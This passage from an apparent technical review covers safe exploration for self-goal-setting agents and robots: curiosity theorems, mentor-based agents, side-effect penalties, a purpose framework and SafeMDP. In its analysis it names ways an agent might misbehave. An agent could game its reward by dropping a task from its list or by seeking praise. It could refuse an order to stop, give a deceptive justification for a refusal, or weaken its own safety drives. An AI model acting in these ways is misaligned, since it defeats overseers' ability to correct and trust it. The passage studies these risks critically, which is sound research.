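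A goal-setting agent could use this method, because it works with any exploration bonus and needs no assigned task. But each guarantee covers one plan, and the algorithm makes a new plan after every step, with the current position as home. If each of 100 successive plans carried the full 2% risk allowed, and the risks were independent, the robot would have a 13% chance of avoiding every trap. The guarantee also depends on what the designer includes in the state. The rover's state is its position, so it would still count as safe if it crushed something valuable and then drove home. Other algorithms, such as the one in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), start from a region known to be safe and expand it cautiously.

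### Why an agent that tries everything meets disaster

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that one common standard of good learning leads to disaster in dangerous environments. Their agents receive rewards between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent with policy π is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

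V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is the history so far, and V\* is the best value available from that point on. This is a lenient standard. An agent in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better from there.

The theorem also needs Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, which says that in the true environment, no course of action brings the value arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but it can't reach a state after which its reward stays almost perfect. Under this assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

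If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself. This outcome isn't necessarily bad. A chess program works just as well without the ability to destroy itself, and the theorem gives no reason to expect harm in a room from which people have removed every hazard.

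The proof compares the real environment with an imaginary one. Suppose an agent keeps returning to the top of a cliff but jumps only three times in its whole life. The imaginary environment is identical to the real one, except that a fourth jump brings maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has experienced rules this out. In the imaginary environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the agent stands on the cliff. But the agent never jumps again, so it gets the same rewards as in the real environment, and its value stays short of 1. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal.

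The same argument works for any finite number of jumps and for any other plan that a computer could carry out. An asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every such plan as long as the opportunity recurs. If each try has a probability of at least ε > 0 of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Exploring less and less often does not necessarily help. Suppose that an agent's t-th choice is fatal with probability 1/(t + 1). Its chance of surviving 99 choices is

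1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 = 1/100

or 1%, and it continues to fall toward zero. If the t-th choice is instead fatal with probability 1/(t + 1)², the chance of surviving n choices is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)). That is 50.5% after 99 choices and never falls below one half. The risk of a single choice shrinks to zero in both cases, but only in the second do the risks add up to a finite total. An agent that tried a dangerous plan as rarely as this would almost certainly stop trying it at some point, and an asymptotically optimal agent can't stop.

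### Which goal-setting agents try everything

The theorem as stated does not cover goal-setting agents, because they reward themselves for goals that keep changing and they need not be optimal in every possible environment. But the final step of the proof doesn't depend on the agent's motive. Any agent that keeps trying a plan with a fixed chance of disaster will eventually meet disaster. Cohen and colleagues did not examine rules for selecting goals, so applying their argument to such rules is an inference.

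An agent that draws goals uniformly from a fixed list keeps trying every goal on it. An agent that favours rarely visited goals does too if the list is finite, because a neglected goal gains weight until the agent returns to it. The rule in *CURIOUS* also keeps trying every goal, because its random share ε gave even the hopeless goal in the earlier example 5% of the practice. If each attempt at that goal has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of surviving is about 61% after 1,000 episodes and 0.7% after 10,000.

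An agent that chooses goals only by learning progress, with none picked at random, is not guaranteed to keep repeating a goal, and neither is one that prefers goals of intermediate difficulty. Either agent might eventually abandon a dangerous goal, although chance differences in measured progress can bring a dropped goal back. An agent that explores only when it expects to gain more than a fixed amount of information should also eventually stop exploring, if there is only a finite amount to learn.

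Random actions can undo any of this. If an agent acts at random on 10% of its steps and has five actions to choose from, it has at least a 2% chance of taking any given action at each step, whatever its goal. Its chance of carrying out a particular sequence of five actions over any five steps is therefore at least three in a billion. An agent that ran forever would eventually carry out every such sequence, but a real robot would probably wear out first. The theorem gives no time scale, so it can't show that a robot with a working life of ten years is in danger.

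Some mathematicians have studied agents that set their own goals, but they assumed that every mistake is recoverable. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) presents DisCo, an algorithm that learns to reach every state within about L steps of the start, adding one state at a time. It tries every action many times in each state it has learned to reach, and stops when it is confident that no other states are close enough. In *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2021), the agent looks at the goals that seem to lie within L steps and picks the one it is least certain how to reach. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small.

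These agents eventually stop exploring, but they may try a fatal action many times first. The proofs rule out lasting harm by assuming that the agent has a reset action, which always returns it to the start from any state. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (2023) keeps this assumption. The assumption is hard to drop because the 2021 paper proves that in some environments any algorithm without a reset needs exponentially more steps. A simulator can provide a reset, but a robot that has fallen off a cliff cannot return to the start.

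### Stopping, asking and assuming the worst

The curiosity theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs may stop exploring because it expects more reward from a safe action. In their example, the safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. Trying the second action early is worthwhile. If it has still given nothing at step 100, the probability that it never will has risen to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. The agent therefore stops trying the second action, and never finds out if it would have given a reward from step 101.

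Stopping also doesn't protect an agent that doesn't yet know what is dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them can't guarantee a good result, so it needs outside information or help.

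Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, which may be a person or a program that people already trust. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. There is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. This guarantee is weaker than optimality. In small grid worlds with traps, Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps. It earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, and more than its mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee explores safely if its mentor does, but it can still walk into a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

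Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed that danger with an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. It lets a mentor act instead when the mentor looks likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

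The safety proof imagines a hell where the curiosity proof imagines a paradise. For any event E within a set limit of computational complexity, the agent considers a model that matches the real world until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until E happens, no evidence can count against this model any more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set and the agent avoids causing E. If w_E is the probability the agent gave this model at the start, then

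P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

The designer doesn't have to describe E or even know that it is possible. But if w_E is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999, and computing with so many models is intractable in any rich environment. The guarantee also applies to good events. This is a serious drawback for a goal-setting agent, because using a skill that nobody has performed before is also an unprecedented event. Such an agent might learn little beyond what its mentor had shown it.

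A third approach uses a measure of similarity between situations instead of beliefs about whole worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Even with the similarity assumption, in the worst case an agent either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a standard algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

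The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to earning reward in environments with irreversible changes. Before acting, the agent looks for a nearby state in which the mentor demonstrated the same action, and asks for help if it finds none. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. If n is 4 and T is a million, this comes to about 250,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. The agent must also be able to measure similarity perfectly, which no current method can do.

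Agents that set their own goals would probably need more help than these figures suggest, although Plaut and colleagues did not study such agents. A mentor has to know what the agent is trying to do, so the goal would have to be part of the state. Adding three coordinates for a target raises n from 4 to 7 and the number of questions to about 420,000. The full bound also grows with the spread of the states the agent visits. A novelty-seeking agent keeps increasing that spread, so it might never become self-sufficient.

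### Keeping future tasks possible

A mentor can steer an agent away from damage, but an agent without one needs another incentive to avoid it. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state doesn't work well when the task itself requires a permanent change. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of making an omelette. Once the agent has broken an egg, it can't restore the starting state, so it loses no more reward by setting fire to the kitchen.

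They instead reward the agent for keeping other tasks possible. In state s, the extra reward is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i will come next, and β, unrelated to the β in the pessimistic agent, sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, where γ is the discount factor. V_i(s) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to complete task i from s. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can put flowers in a vase in five steps, then V_i is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it has broken the vase, V_i is 0. Krakovna and colleagues give every possible state an equal chance of being the next goal, so the possible goals include every state in which the vase is whole, and an agent that has broken the vase can't reach any of them.

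This reward can also make the agent interfere with other people. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish toward a customer who will eat it. An agent rewarded for keeping every task possible takes the dish off the belt, because sushi that has been eaten can't be used in a later task. They call this an interference incentive. It exists if the agent, with no current task, could earn more extra reward than it would by following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

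To remove the incentive, they compare the agent's state s with s′, the state that the baseline policy would have reached by the same time. If task i takes N steps from s and N′ steps from s′, its value becomes the expected value of

γ^max(N, N′)

If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, N′ is infinite and the value is zero, so the agent gains nothing by saving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the agent's incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible outcome.

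They also tested the method in small grid worlds. An exact version caused no side effects and no interference wherever it could run, but ran out of memory on the largest world. An approximate version using a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. It also broke the vase in about 12% of episodes. These figures come from the last 1,000 episodes of training, after up to 50,000 episodes in the vase world, so they don't show that the agent was safe while learning. Krakovna and colleagues treat safe exploration as a separate problem because the agent may do damage before it has learned their reward, which removes the incentive to do so.

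Any fixed choice of baseline has drawbacks in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a set of test worlds where patterns grow and change by themselves. Besides the problems that Amodei and colleagues raised, comparing the world with one where the agent never acted requires a simulation and may encourage the agent to cancel out its own good effects. Some related penalties, including attainable utility preservation, instead use a baseline where the agent stops acting now. An agent driving a car might then treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive choice. In worlds with much randomness, almost every state is unique, which makes it hard to measure what the agent can still reach.

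### When the agent supplies the future tasks

The future-task method seems well suited to a goal-setting agent. Such an agent already has many goals, and it often has a single network that estimates how well it can reach each one. The approximate version of the method uses the same kind of network. The obvious shortcut is to use the agent's own goals as the future tasks. No one appears to have tested this, but the formula suggests several problems.

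Suppose that F(i) is the share of practice the agent gives to goal i, and that it chooses goals by learning progress. Mastered goals then get no weight, so an agent that had become perfect at arranging flowers could break the vase without penalty. Giving 5% of practice to randomly chosen goals would restore a little protection, but far less than for a goal at which the agent was improving. Anything its goals don't cover would have no protection, however much it mattered to people.

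The agent could also raise its extra reward by changing F. Suppose it has two equally likely future tasks, each with a value close to 1, only one of which needs the vase. Breaking the vase cuts the sum from about 1 to about ½. If the agent then drops the vase task from its list, the sum returns to about 1. To prevent this, people would have to keep control of F, either by giving all states equal weight or by learning the weights from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest for future work.

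Even then, the method needs a current task. Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value that lets the agent complete that task. If the task is whatever goal the agent has just chosen, and it has chosen to break the vase, this procedure will lower β until the agent can break it. A designer could fix β in advance, but a value high enough to save the vase might also stop the agent from making harmless irreversible changes, such as breaking an egg.

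## Formal frameworks for keeping self-chosen goals within human purposes

The future-task reward works only if people decide which future tasks count and how much. Several researchers have tried to work out how people could do this for an agent that picks its own goals. The most detailed attempt is *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, by Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024). They worry that robots that pursue anything surprising will learn many things no user needs. Such a robot might also search a personal bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room.

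PILLAR-Robots, a research project funded by the European Union, proposes giving the robot a purpose, meaning what a designer or user wants from it, stated independently of any particular environment. ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots* describes the project's aim as robots that determine their own goals in places unknown at design time, while doing tasks compatible with their designers' wishes.

Baldassarre and colleagues begin with open-ended learning that has no purpose. The robot explores freely, and then someone tests it on tasks drawn at random from everything a user might ask for. The aim is the highest average reward over those tasks. A robot can practise most of them in a bare laboratory, but not in a kitchen. If a kitchen offered 10,000 possible goals and only 100 involved fruit, a robot that practised them all equally would spend 1% of its time on fruit. A purpose such as "sort the fruit"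 would concentrate practice on those 100. But a purpose only determines what the robot gets good at, so people have to state prohibitions separately.

### Purposes, desires and states of the world

The framework has three levels. The human level contains purposes and the specific sights that would satisfy them in a given place. The robot level contains desires, which are the robot's internal versions of purposes, and the specific observations that would satisfy those desires. The third level is the domain, which includes the physical surroundings and the robot's body.

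A robot's desires include needs, which the designer hardwires, and missions, which the robot learns. Examples of needs are keeping the battery charged and collecting enough pictures of fruit to train a classifier. Most missions encode what a user wants, but a robot might also create some for itself as means to its other desires. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest hardwiring ethical constraints as needs.

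Suppose a user wants the fruit sorted, and the designer wants nothing broken. In a kitchen with apples, pears, a pot and a plate, the levels look like this:

| Level | Sort the fruit | Do not break objects |
|---|---|---|
| Human purpose | Each kind of fruit has its own container | No object is broken |
| Robot desire | A mission learned from the user | A need hardwired by the designer |
| Robot's observations | Camera images of apples in the pot and pears on the plate | Camera images of a broken pot or plate, which it must avoid |
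| Domain | The physical arrangements that produce the first set of images | The physical states that produce the second set |

In another kitchen, the same purpose might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case. The desire also stays the same, while the observations and physical states change.

To define a purpose exactly, Baldassarre and colleagues use a purpose space, whose dimensions are the features that matter. For sorting, these could be the number of fruits outside any container and the number sharing a container with another kind. A utility function u gives each point in the space a value. The purpose is the set of points whose value is not zero:

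P^U = {p : u(p) ≠ 0}

In the simplest case, only the point (0, 0) has any utility. A prohibition assigns negative utility, so "do not break objects" could assign −1 to every state with at least one broken object. A desire Ω^U is a similar set in the robot's own desire space.

Let p(s) be the point that the human assigns to a physical state s after perceiving it, and ω(s) the point that the robot assigns. In a domain d, the purpose and the desire each pick out a set of states:

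G_human(d) = {s in d : p(s) is in P^U}

G_robot(d) = {s in d : ω(s) is in Ω^U}

The robot's desire is aligned with the purpose if these two sets are the same in every domain. Baldassarre and colleagues call this triangular alignment. The human and the robot have different senses and may represent fruit in different ways, but the same states of the world must satisfy both the purpose and the desire.

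### When alignment is possible

If a given state always looks the same to the robot, these definitions imply that an aligned desire exists if and only if every state in the human's set looks different to the robot from every state outside it. If a state in the set looked identical to one outside it, the robot would have to count both or neither, and it would be wrong about one. If there is no such pair, the designer can define the desire as the set of all observations that states in the human's set produce, and the match is exact.

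The condition applies across domains as well as within them. If a robot works in both a kitchen and a toy shop and the user wants only real fruit sorted, it can't have an aligned desire unless it can tell real fruit from plastic. Similarly, a robot whose camera misses hairline cracks can't fully represent "do not break objects". Both robots need better sensors, and better training won't help. Even when an aligned desire exists, the robot may fail to learn it.

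Agreement on states is also not quite enough, because the sets contain every state whose utility isn't zero. A human who gives broken plates a utility of −1 and a robot that gives them +1 therefore pick out the same states. Missions avoid this problem because Baldassarre and colleagues define them as inheriting their utility from the purpose. But a hardwired need has its own utility function, and the designer has to get its sign right.

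Exact agreement may not be achievable, so the framework allows partial alignment, and Baldassarre and colleagues suggest measuring how far the two sets overlap. For safety, the kind of error matters more than the amount. A robot that recognises 950 of the 1,000 arrangements that count as sorted fruit will sometimes keep working after it has finished. If it recognises 950 of the 1,000 ways to break something in the kitchen, the overlap is the same, but it treats the other 50 as harmless, and a robot that seeks novelty could well find them.

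Formally, an alignment function connects each point of the mission to a point of the purpose. A mission is therefore correct by definition, but the robot may learn the wrong function. In one example, a user says "Robot: well done!" after ten successes, always when the apples are in the pot. The robot could conclude that the user wants fruit sorted, or apples in pots. It could also learn to seek the praise itself, which would be a form of reward hacking.

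A purpose can also be missing altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) models a world with limited resources in which the agent's reward covers only some of the features a person cares about. Under certain conditions, optimising any fixed reward of this kind eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off. In the kitchen, a robot told only to sort fruit might break crockery because careful handling takes time. The theorem depends on those conditions and on the reward staying fixed, so it doesn't cover every incomplete list of purposes. Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a user who watches the robot and keeps refining its purposes, which should help as long as the early mistakes are reversible.

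### Choosing between desires

A robot with several desires must decide which to serve, a problem that Baldassarre and colleagues call arbitration. They describe a soft method and a strict one. The soft method multiplies each desire's utility by a priority, so the robot can trade one desire against another. The strict method puts desires in a hierarchy, in which some must be fully satisfied before others influence behaviour.

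The soft method puts a price on safety. Suppose the robot can rush and sort all the fruit before dinner, for a utility of 1, or work carefully and sort only part of it, for 0.8. Rushing has a probability q of breaking a plate, which has utility −1 and priority w. If the robot adds up the weighted utilities, it will rush whenever

1 − qw > 0.8

or q < 0.2/w. With w = 2 it accepts any risk of breakage below 10%, and with w = 20 any risk below 1%. Raising the priority makes the robot more careful, but no finite priority makes it refuse every risk.

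A strict hierarchy has the opposite fault. If a visitor drops a glass, the desire that no object be broken can't be satisfied again until someone clears up, so the robot stops sorting fruit. The designer could count only objects that the robot itself breaks, but then the robot has to work out what would have happened without it, as in the baseline comparisons of Krakovna and colleagues. If the top desire is to have no chance of breaking anything, the robot would stand still, because almost any movement of its arm carries some risk. The designer therefore has to set an acceptable level of risk.

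Timing can also cause arbitration to fail. One simple example in the framework is an energy need whose utility is 1 − b while the robot touches the charger and 0 everywhere else, where b is the battery level. Suppose that sorting fruit is worth 0.8, both desires have priority 1, and the robot always pursues whichever is worth more at the moment. It then leaves for the charger only when b falls below 0.2. If the journey uses a quarter of a full battery, the robot runs out of power on the way.

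A robot that plans ahead avoids this but may learn to run its battery down before every visit to the charger, which is worse. Suppose the charger restores a tenth of the battery per step. A robot that arrives with b = 0.3 collects 0.7 + 0.6 + … + 0.1 = 2.8 in utility while it charges, whereas one that arrives with b = 0.1 collects 4.5. Baldassarre and colleagues chose this need for illustration, and a designer could fix the problem by assigning utility to a charged battery wherever the robot is. The example still shows that even a hardwired need can contain a badly specified reward.

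Priorities may have to change during the day, for example to give safety more weight when children or animals are present. Baldassarre and colleagues recommend changing only the priorities, not the utility functions. The robot would need to notice the child, and the designer would need to decide who may raise or lower a priority. In earlier work, *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro had the robot balance its own drives. This is convenient for battery charge and curiosity, but a robot that could rebalance its safety needs could also weaken them.

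### Rules that must hold all the time

The utility functions in the framework value single observed states, and a robot can turn them into the usual reward for reaching a goal. This suits sorting fruit, where what matters is how things end up. Many safety rules concern what happens along the way. The difference is easy to write down. If G is a set of goal states and B a set of forbidden ones, then

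- a goal requires that s_t is in G at some time t
- a safety rule requires that s_t is outside B at every time t

A robot could cut through a forbidden room to fetch a basket, and the fruit would end up arranged the same way as if it had gone around. Interrupting a conversation also leaves no physical trace. Breaking a plate leaves pieces, but if the purpose counts only broken objects in the kitchen, the robot could satisfy it by carrying them outside.

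Much of this is easy to fix. The framework already has a way to mark states as bad, so the robot has to check for them at every step instead of only at the end. Baldassarre and colleagues seem to intend this when they describe a safety desire that stays fully satisfied while the robot cleans the house, although their definition of a purpose doesn't include time. Some rules depend on the past, such as a limit of three interruptions a day. The designer can handle these by adding a count of the day's interruptions to the state and forbidding any state where the count reaches four.

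Checking for forbidden states doesn't prevent them, however. Suppose a robot is moving toward a vase one metre away and needs a metre and a half to stop. Nothing has broken yet, but the robot can no longer avoid a collision. The forbidden set must therefore also include every state from which the robot can't be sure of staying safe. To compute this larger set, the designer needs a model of how the robot moves.

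Robotics researchers already distinguish goals to achieve from goals to maintain. Merrick (2016), in *Experience-Based Generation of Maintenance and Achievement Goals on a Mobile Robot*, worked on a robot that generated both kinds from experience. A maintenance goal is closer to a safety rule, but a robot can usually violate one and then restore the required condition, as a thermostat does with temperature. Restoring the condition afterwards is not enough for a rule against injuring people.

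### Finding goals and gaining skill

Even with the right desires and priorities, a robot in a new kitchen must find out which states would satisfy them. Baldassarre and colleagues refer to this as grounding a purpose in goals. A robot sorting fruit might experiment by putting an apple in a colander, see that the apple stays there, and count the colander as a container.

A robot can't learn to follow "do not break objects" safely by experimenting, because if it learns which objects are fragile only by handling them, it will break some. It has to start with that knowledge or get it from someone. Plaut and colleagues reached the same conclusion about irreversible mistakes in general. A designer therefore has reason to ground the prohibitions first and let the robot discover the rest.

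The robot must then learn the skills, and intrinsic motivation can still drive practice on goals that serve the purpose. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (2025) implemented this in a system called Purpose-Directed Open-Ended Learning. The user speaks a purpose, a language model picks out the relevant objects in view, and the robot explores near them and earns its own rewards for interacting with them. The tests used a simulated arm with a camera and gripper, and a table that also held irrelevant objects. The system addresses the wasted time that motivated the framework but does less for safety, since a robot that focuses on fruit can still damage it.

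PILLAR-Robots planned to go further, with algorithms for acquiring purposes and ways to bias perception and decisions toward them, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. It also planned demonstrators at technology readiness level 5, which means testing in a relevant environment rather than only in a laboratory. The framework still only defines prohibitions and gives examples of them. Baldassarre and colleagues say that the general problem of aligning AI with human values is beyond the scope of their article.

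### What novelty implies about later safety

A designer who has aligned a robot's desires today would like to know whether its behaviour will still be acceptable next year. Sheth and colleagues base their doubts about old safety certificates on a definition of open-endedness, taken from earlier work, that requires both novelty and learnability.

Imagine an observer who watches the system's outputs until time t and then stops learning. Let L(t, k) be the observer's average error in predicting the output at a later time k. The system is novel if, for every t and every later time t′, there is a still later time t\* with

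L(t, t′) < L(t, t\*)

However badly the observer predicts one output, a later one will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if an observer who watches for longer does better, so that for all t < t′ < t\*

L(t, t\*) > L(t′, t\*)

Random static on a screen fails both tests, since it is equally unpredictable at all times and watching more of it doesn't help.

These conditions are weaker than they may look. Suppose the error in predicting an output k steps ahead is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for the next output, 0.9 for the ninth and 0.99 for the ninety-ninth. The system is novel because the error always increases with distance. It is learnable because an observer who has watched for longer is closer to the output being predicted, and so has a smaller error. Yet the error never reaches 1. An open-ended system, by this definition, can become less predictable forever while almost all of the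 increase in error happens early on.

Sheth and colleagues also infer that the average probability the observer gives to the actual output must fall, but this doesn't follow. Error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability. If the observer always gives the actual output a probability of 0.3, the average error is 1.20. If it later gives 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half, the average error rises to 2.36, but the average probability also rises, to 0.455. A system can therefore count as novel because of occasional large surprises, even if it is usually easier to predict than before. For safety, that may be the worse case, because a long run of predictable behaviour could persuade people to stop watching.

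Neither condition mentions harm, so inferring danger from them requires a further assumption. The formula for a failed certificate calculates the expected harm of both outputs from what the observer knew when issuing the certificate, so it describes a risk the observer could already have foreseen. A later output is more worrying if the observer estimates its expected harm to be below the limit when the true figure is above it. Showing that this will happen would require showing that people underestimate the harm of unfamiliar outputs, which is plausible but doesn't follow from novelty.

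A certificate can remain valid if it covers everything the system could do, not just what it has done so far. If a robot's arm is too weak to break anything in the room, no new goal will change that. The limits in the purpose framework are meant to work similarly by holding in every domain. Such limits are much harder to find for an agent that can write any program or send any message.

Sheth and colleagues' taxonomy of the dangers of open-ended AI begins with unpredictability, followed by the loss of control that comes with creativity, which Ecoffet and colleagues had already described. Under misalignment, Sheth and colleagues include designers who build the wrong values into the process, agents that develop drives of their own, and components that are each well behaved but produce harm together. They acknowledge that the failure of an alignment certificate can't be derived from novelty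 and learnability alone, because it also requires some measure of human values. Another category is poor traceability. When small early differences have large later effects, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a harmful behaviour arose.

Their proposed remedies are mostly topics for future research. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* summarises two of them: evaluations of risks that emerge over long periods of exploration, and methods to monitor whether a system stays aligned as it changes.

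### Teaching an agent which goals to form

People can also influence goals without stating a purpose in advance. Researchers working on teachable autotelic agents draw on child development. Children invent their own games, but adults also name things for them, suggest activities and help when they get stuck.

The IMAGINE algorithm recombines goal sentences from a simulated partner, which describes what the agent has just done. The partner's descriptions therefore affect which goals the agent can set. For example, if the partner never describes breaking things, the agent has no sentence about breaking to pursue or recombine. This safeguard works only while language is the agent's sole source of goals, and it doesn't stop the agent from breaking things while pursuing other goals.

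In *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia et al., 2022), a simulated partner directly suggested goals to an agent that arranged blocks on a table. In some episodes the agent practised configurations it had discovered for itself, and in others the partner proposed one just beyond what it knew. The agent could later rehearse the suggestions it had failed at. With only a few suggestions, it learned to build stacks of five blocks, which it didn't manage alone.

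The experiment shows that occasional advice can change what a goal-setting agent learns, which is encouraging for supervision. But Akakzia and colleagues measured skill, and their partner only added goals. To use the same method for safety, a partner would also have to discourage goals, and the agent would have to avoid similar goals that the partner never mentioned. A child told not to throw a glass usually understands that the rule also covers plates, but an agent might apply it only to that glass.

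### Agents that may refuse or replace a goal

Goal reasoning comes from a different tradition, automated planning, in which programs called planners search for a sequence of actions that leads to an assigned goal. Most planners keep the goal they are given, but a goal-reasoning agent can suspend it, replace it or add another when circumstances change.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, built an agent that predicts what each action should do and compares the prediction with what it observes. If they differ, the agent looks for an explanation, forms a new goal, and decides which of its goals to pursue now. A fruit-sorting robot with this design might notice smoke, infer that something is burning on the stove, and put off sorting in order to call someone. Unlike an agent driven by learning progress, an agent with this design changes goals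 for a reason that people can inspect. However, it depends on its designers to write suitable rules for forming new goals.

In *AI Rebel Agents*, Coman and Aha (2018) call an agent a "rebel agent" if it can oppose the goals or plans people assign to it, or the behaviour of others around it. They argue that refusal can serve ethics and safety, but they also discuss its risks, including that an agent might justify a refusal deceptively.

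*"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes small humanoid robots programmed to check an order before obeying it. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is able to do it, and should do it now, whether the speaker has the authority to ask, and whether the action would break a rule. In one demonstration, a person tells a robot to walk forward off the edge of a table. The robot refuses because it would fall, but walks when the person promises to catch it. The promise changed the robot's estimate of the danger, although the robot could not check whether the promise was true.

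The ability to refuse can also make a robot less safe. It lets a robot protect a glass vase by declining to drop a pineapple into it, but it also lets the robot protect its own goal by declining to stop sorting when told to. A designer could let the robot refuse orders to act but require it to obey orders to stop, although stopping isn't always safe, as with the robot carrying a heavy box.

Briggs and Scheutz applied their checks to orders from people. A robot that sets its own goals would also have to apply them to its own proposals, many times a day. The check on authority would be of little use for these proposals, because nobody gave an order. The check for rule-breaking would matter most, and the robot would often have to recognise violations in unfamiliar situations.

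## Experiments with agents that choose where to explore under a safety limit

A robot can sometimes judge an unfamiliar place without entering it, by measuring how dangerous the nearby places are. If the ground slopes gently at the edge of the area a rover has explored, the next metre is unlikely to be a cliff. Several algorithms use this idea to keep an agent within a safety limit while it learns. These agents have a fixed task, such as mapping terrain or reaching a destination, and decide only where to go next to learn more.

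### How an agent enlarges a safe region

SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, gives each state a safety value that the agent can measure, with some error, by going there. The agent must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold h. It starts from a small set of states that people know to be safe and repeats five steps:

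1. Estimate the safety value of every state, with a lower and an upper bound. Both bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measurements.
2. Certify every state that must be safe even if the states in the current safe region are only as safe as their lower bounds.
3. Find the expanders, which are certified states where a good measurement would let the agent certify new ones.
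4. Travel to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, passing only through certified states.
5. Measure the safety value there and update the model.

The second step assumes that safety changes gradually. If it can change by at most L per metre, the agent certifies a state s when some state s′ in the safe region satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) is the lower bound at s′ and d is the distance between the two states. Suppose that h is 0.5, L is 0.1 per metre, and the lower bound at state A is 0.8. A state d metres from A then has a safety value of at least 0.8 − 0.1d. This stays at or above 0.5 up to a distance of 3 metres, so the agent certifies everything within 3 metres of A.

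The upper bounds help determine where the agent goes next. If the upper bound at A is 1.0, the best possible measurement there would certify states up to 5 metres away. State B, elsewhere in the safe region, has bounds of 0.6 and 1.1. It currently certifies only states within 1 metre, but a measurement might extend that to 6 metres. The agent goes to B because the gap between the bounds is 0.5 there and only 0.2 at A. If the measurement narrows B's bounds to 0.85 and 0.95, B certifies every state within 3.5 metres.

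The agent may visit a state only if the state has a high safety value and the agent can reach it and return through certified states. With a chosen high probability, an agent that follows these steps never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also certified every state it could safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The guarantee covers the whole exploration, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's covered one plan at a time.

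The test used a simulated rover on real Martian height data, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe slope. A version that ignored expanders was also safe but covered only a small part of the area. Without the requirement to return, the rover soon got stuck, and without the safety limit, it drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe slope. However, the experiment used narrower bounds than the algorithm in the proof, aiming for safety at each step instead of over the whole run, and the researchers had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration.

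### Letting another algorithm propose the targets

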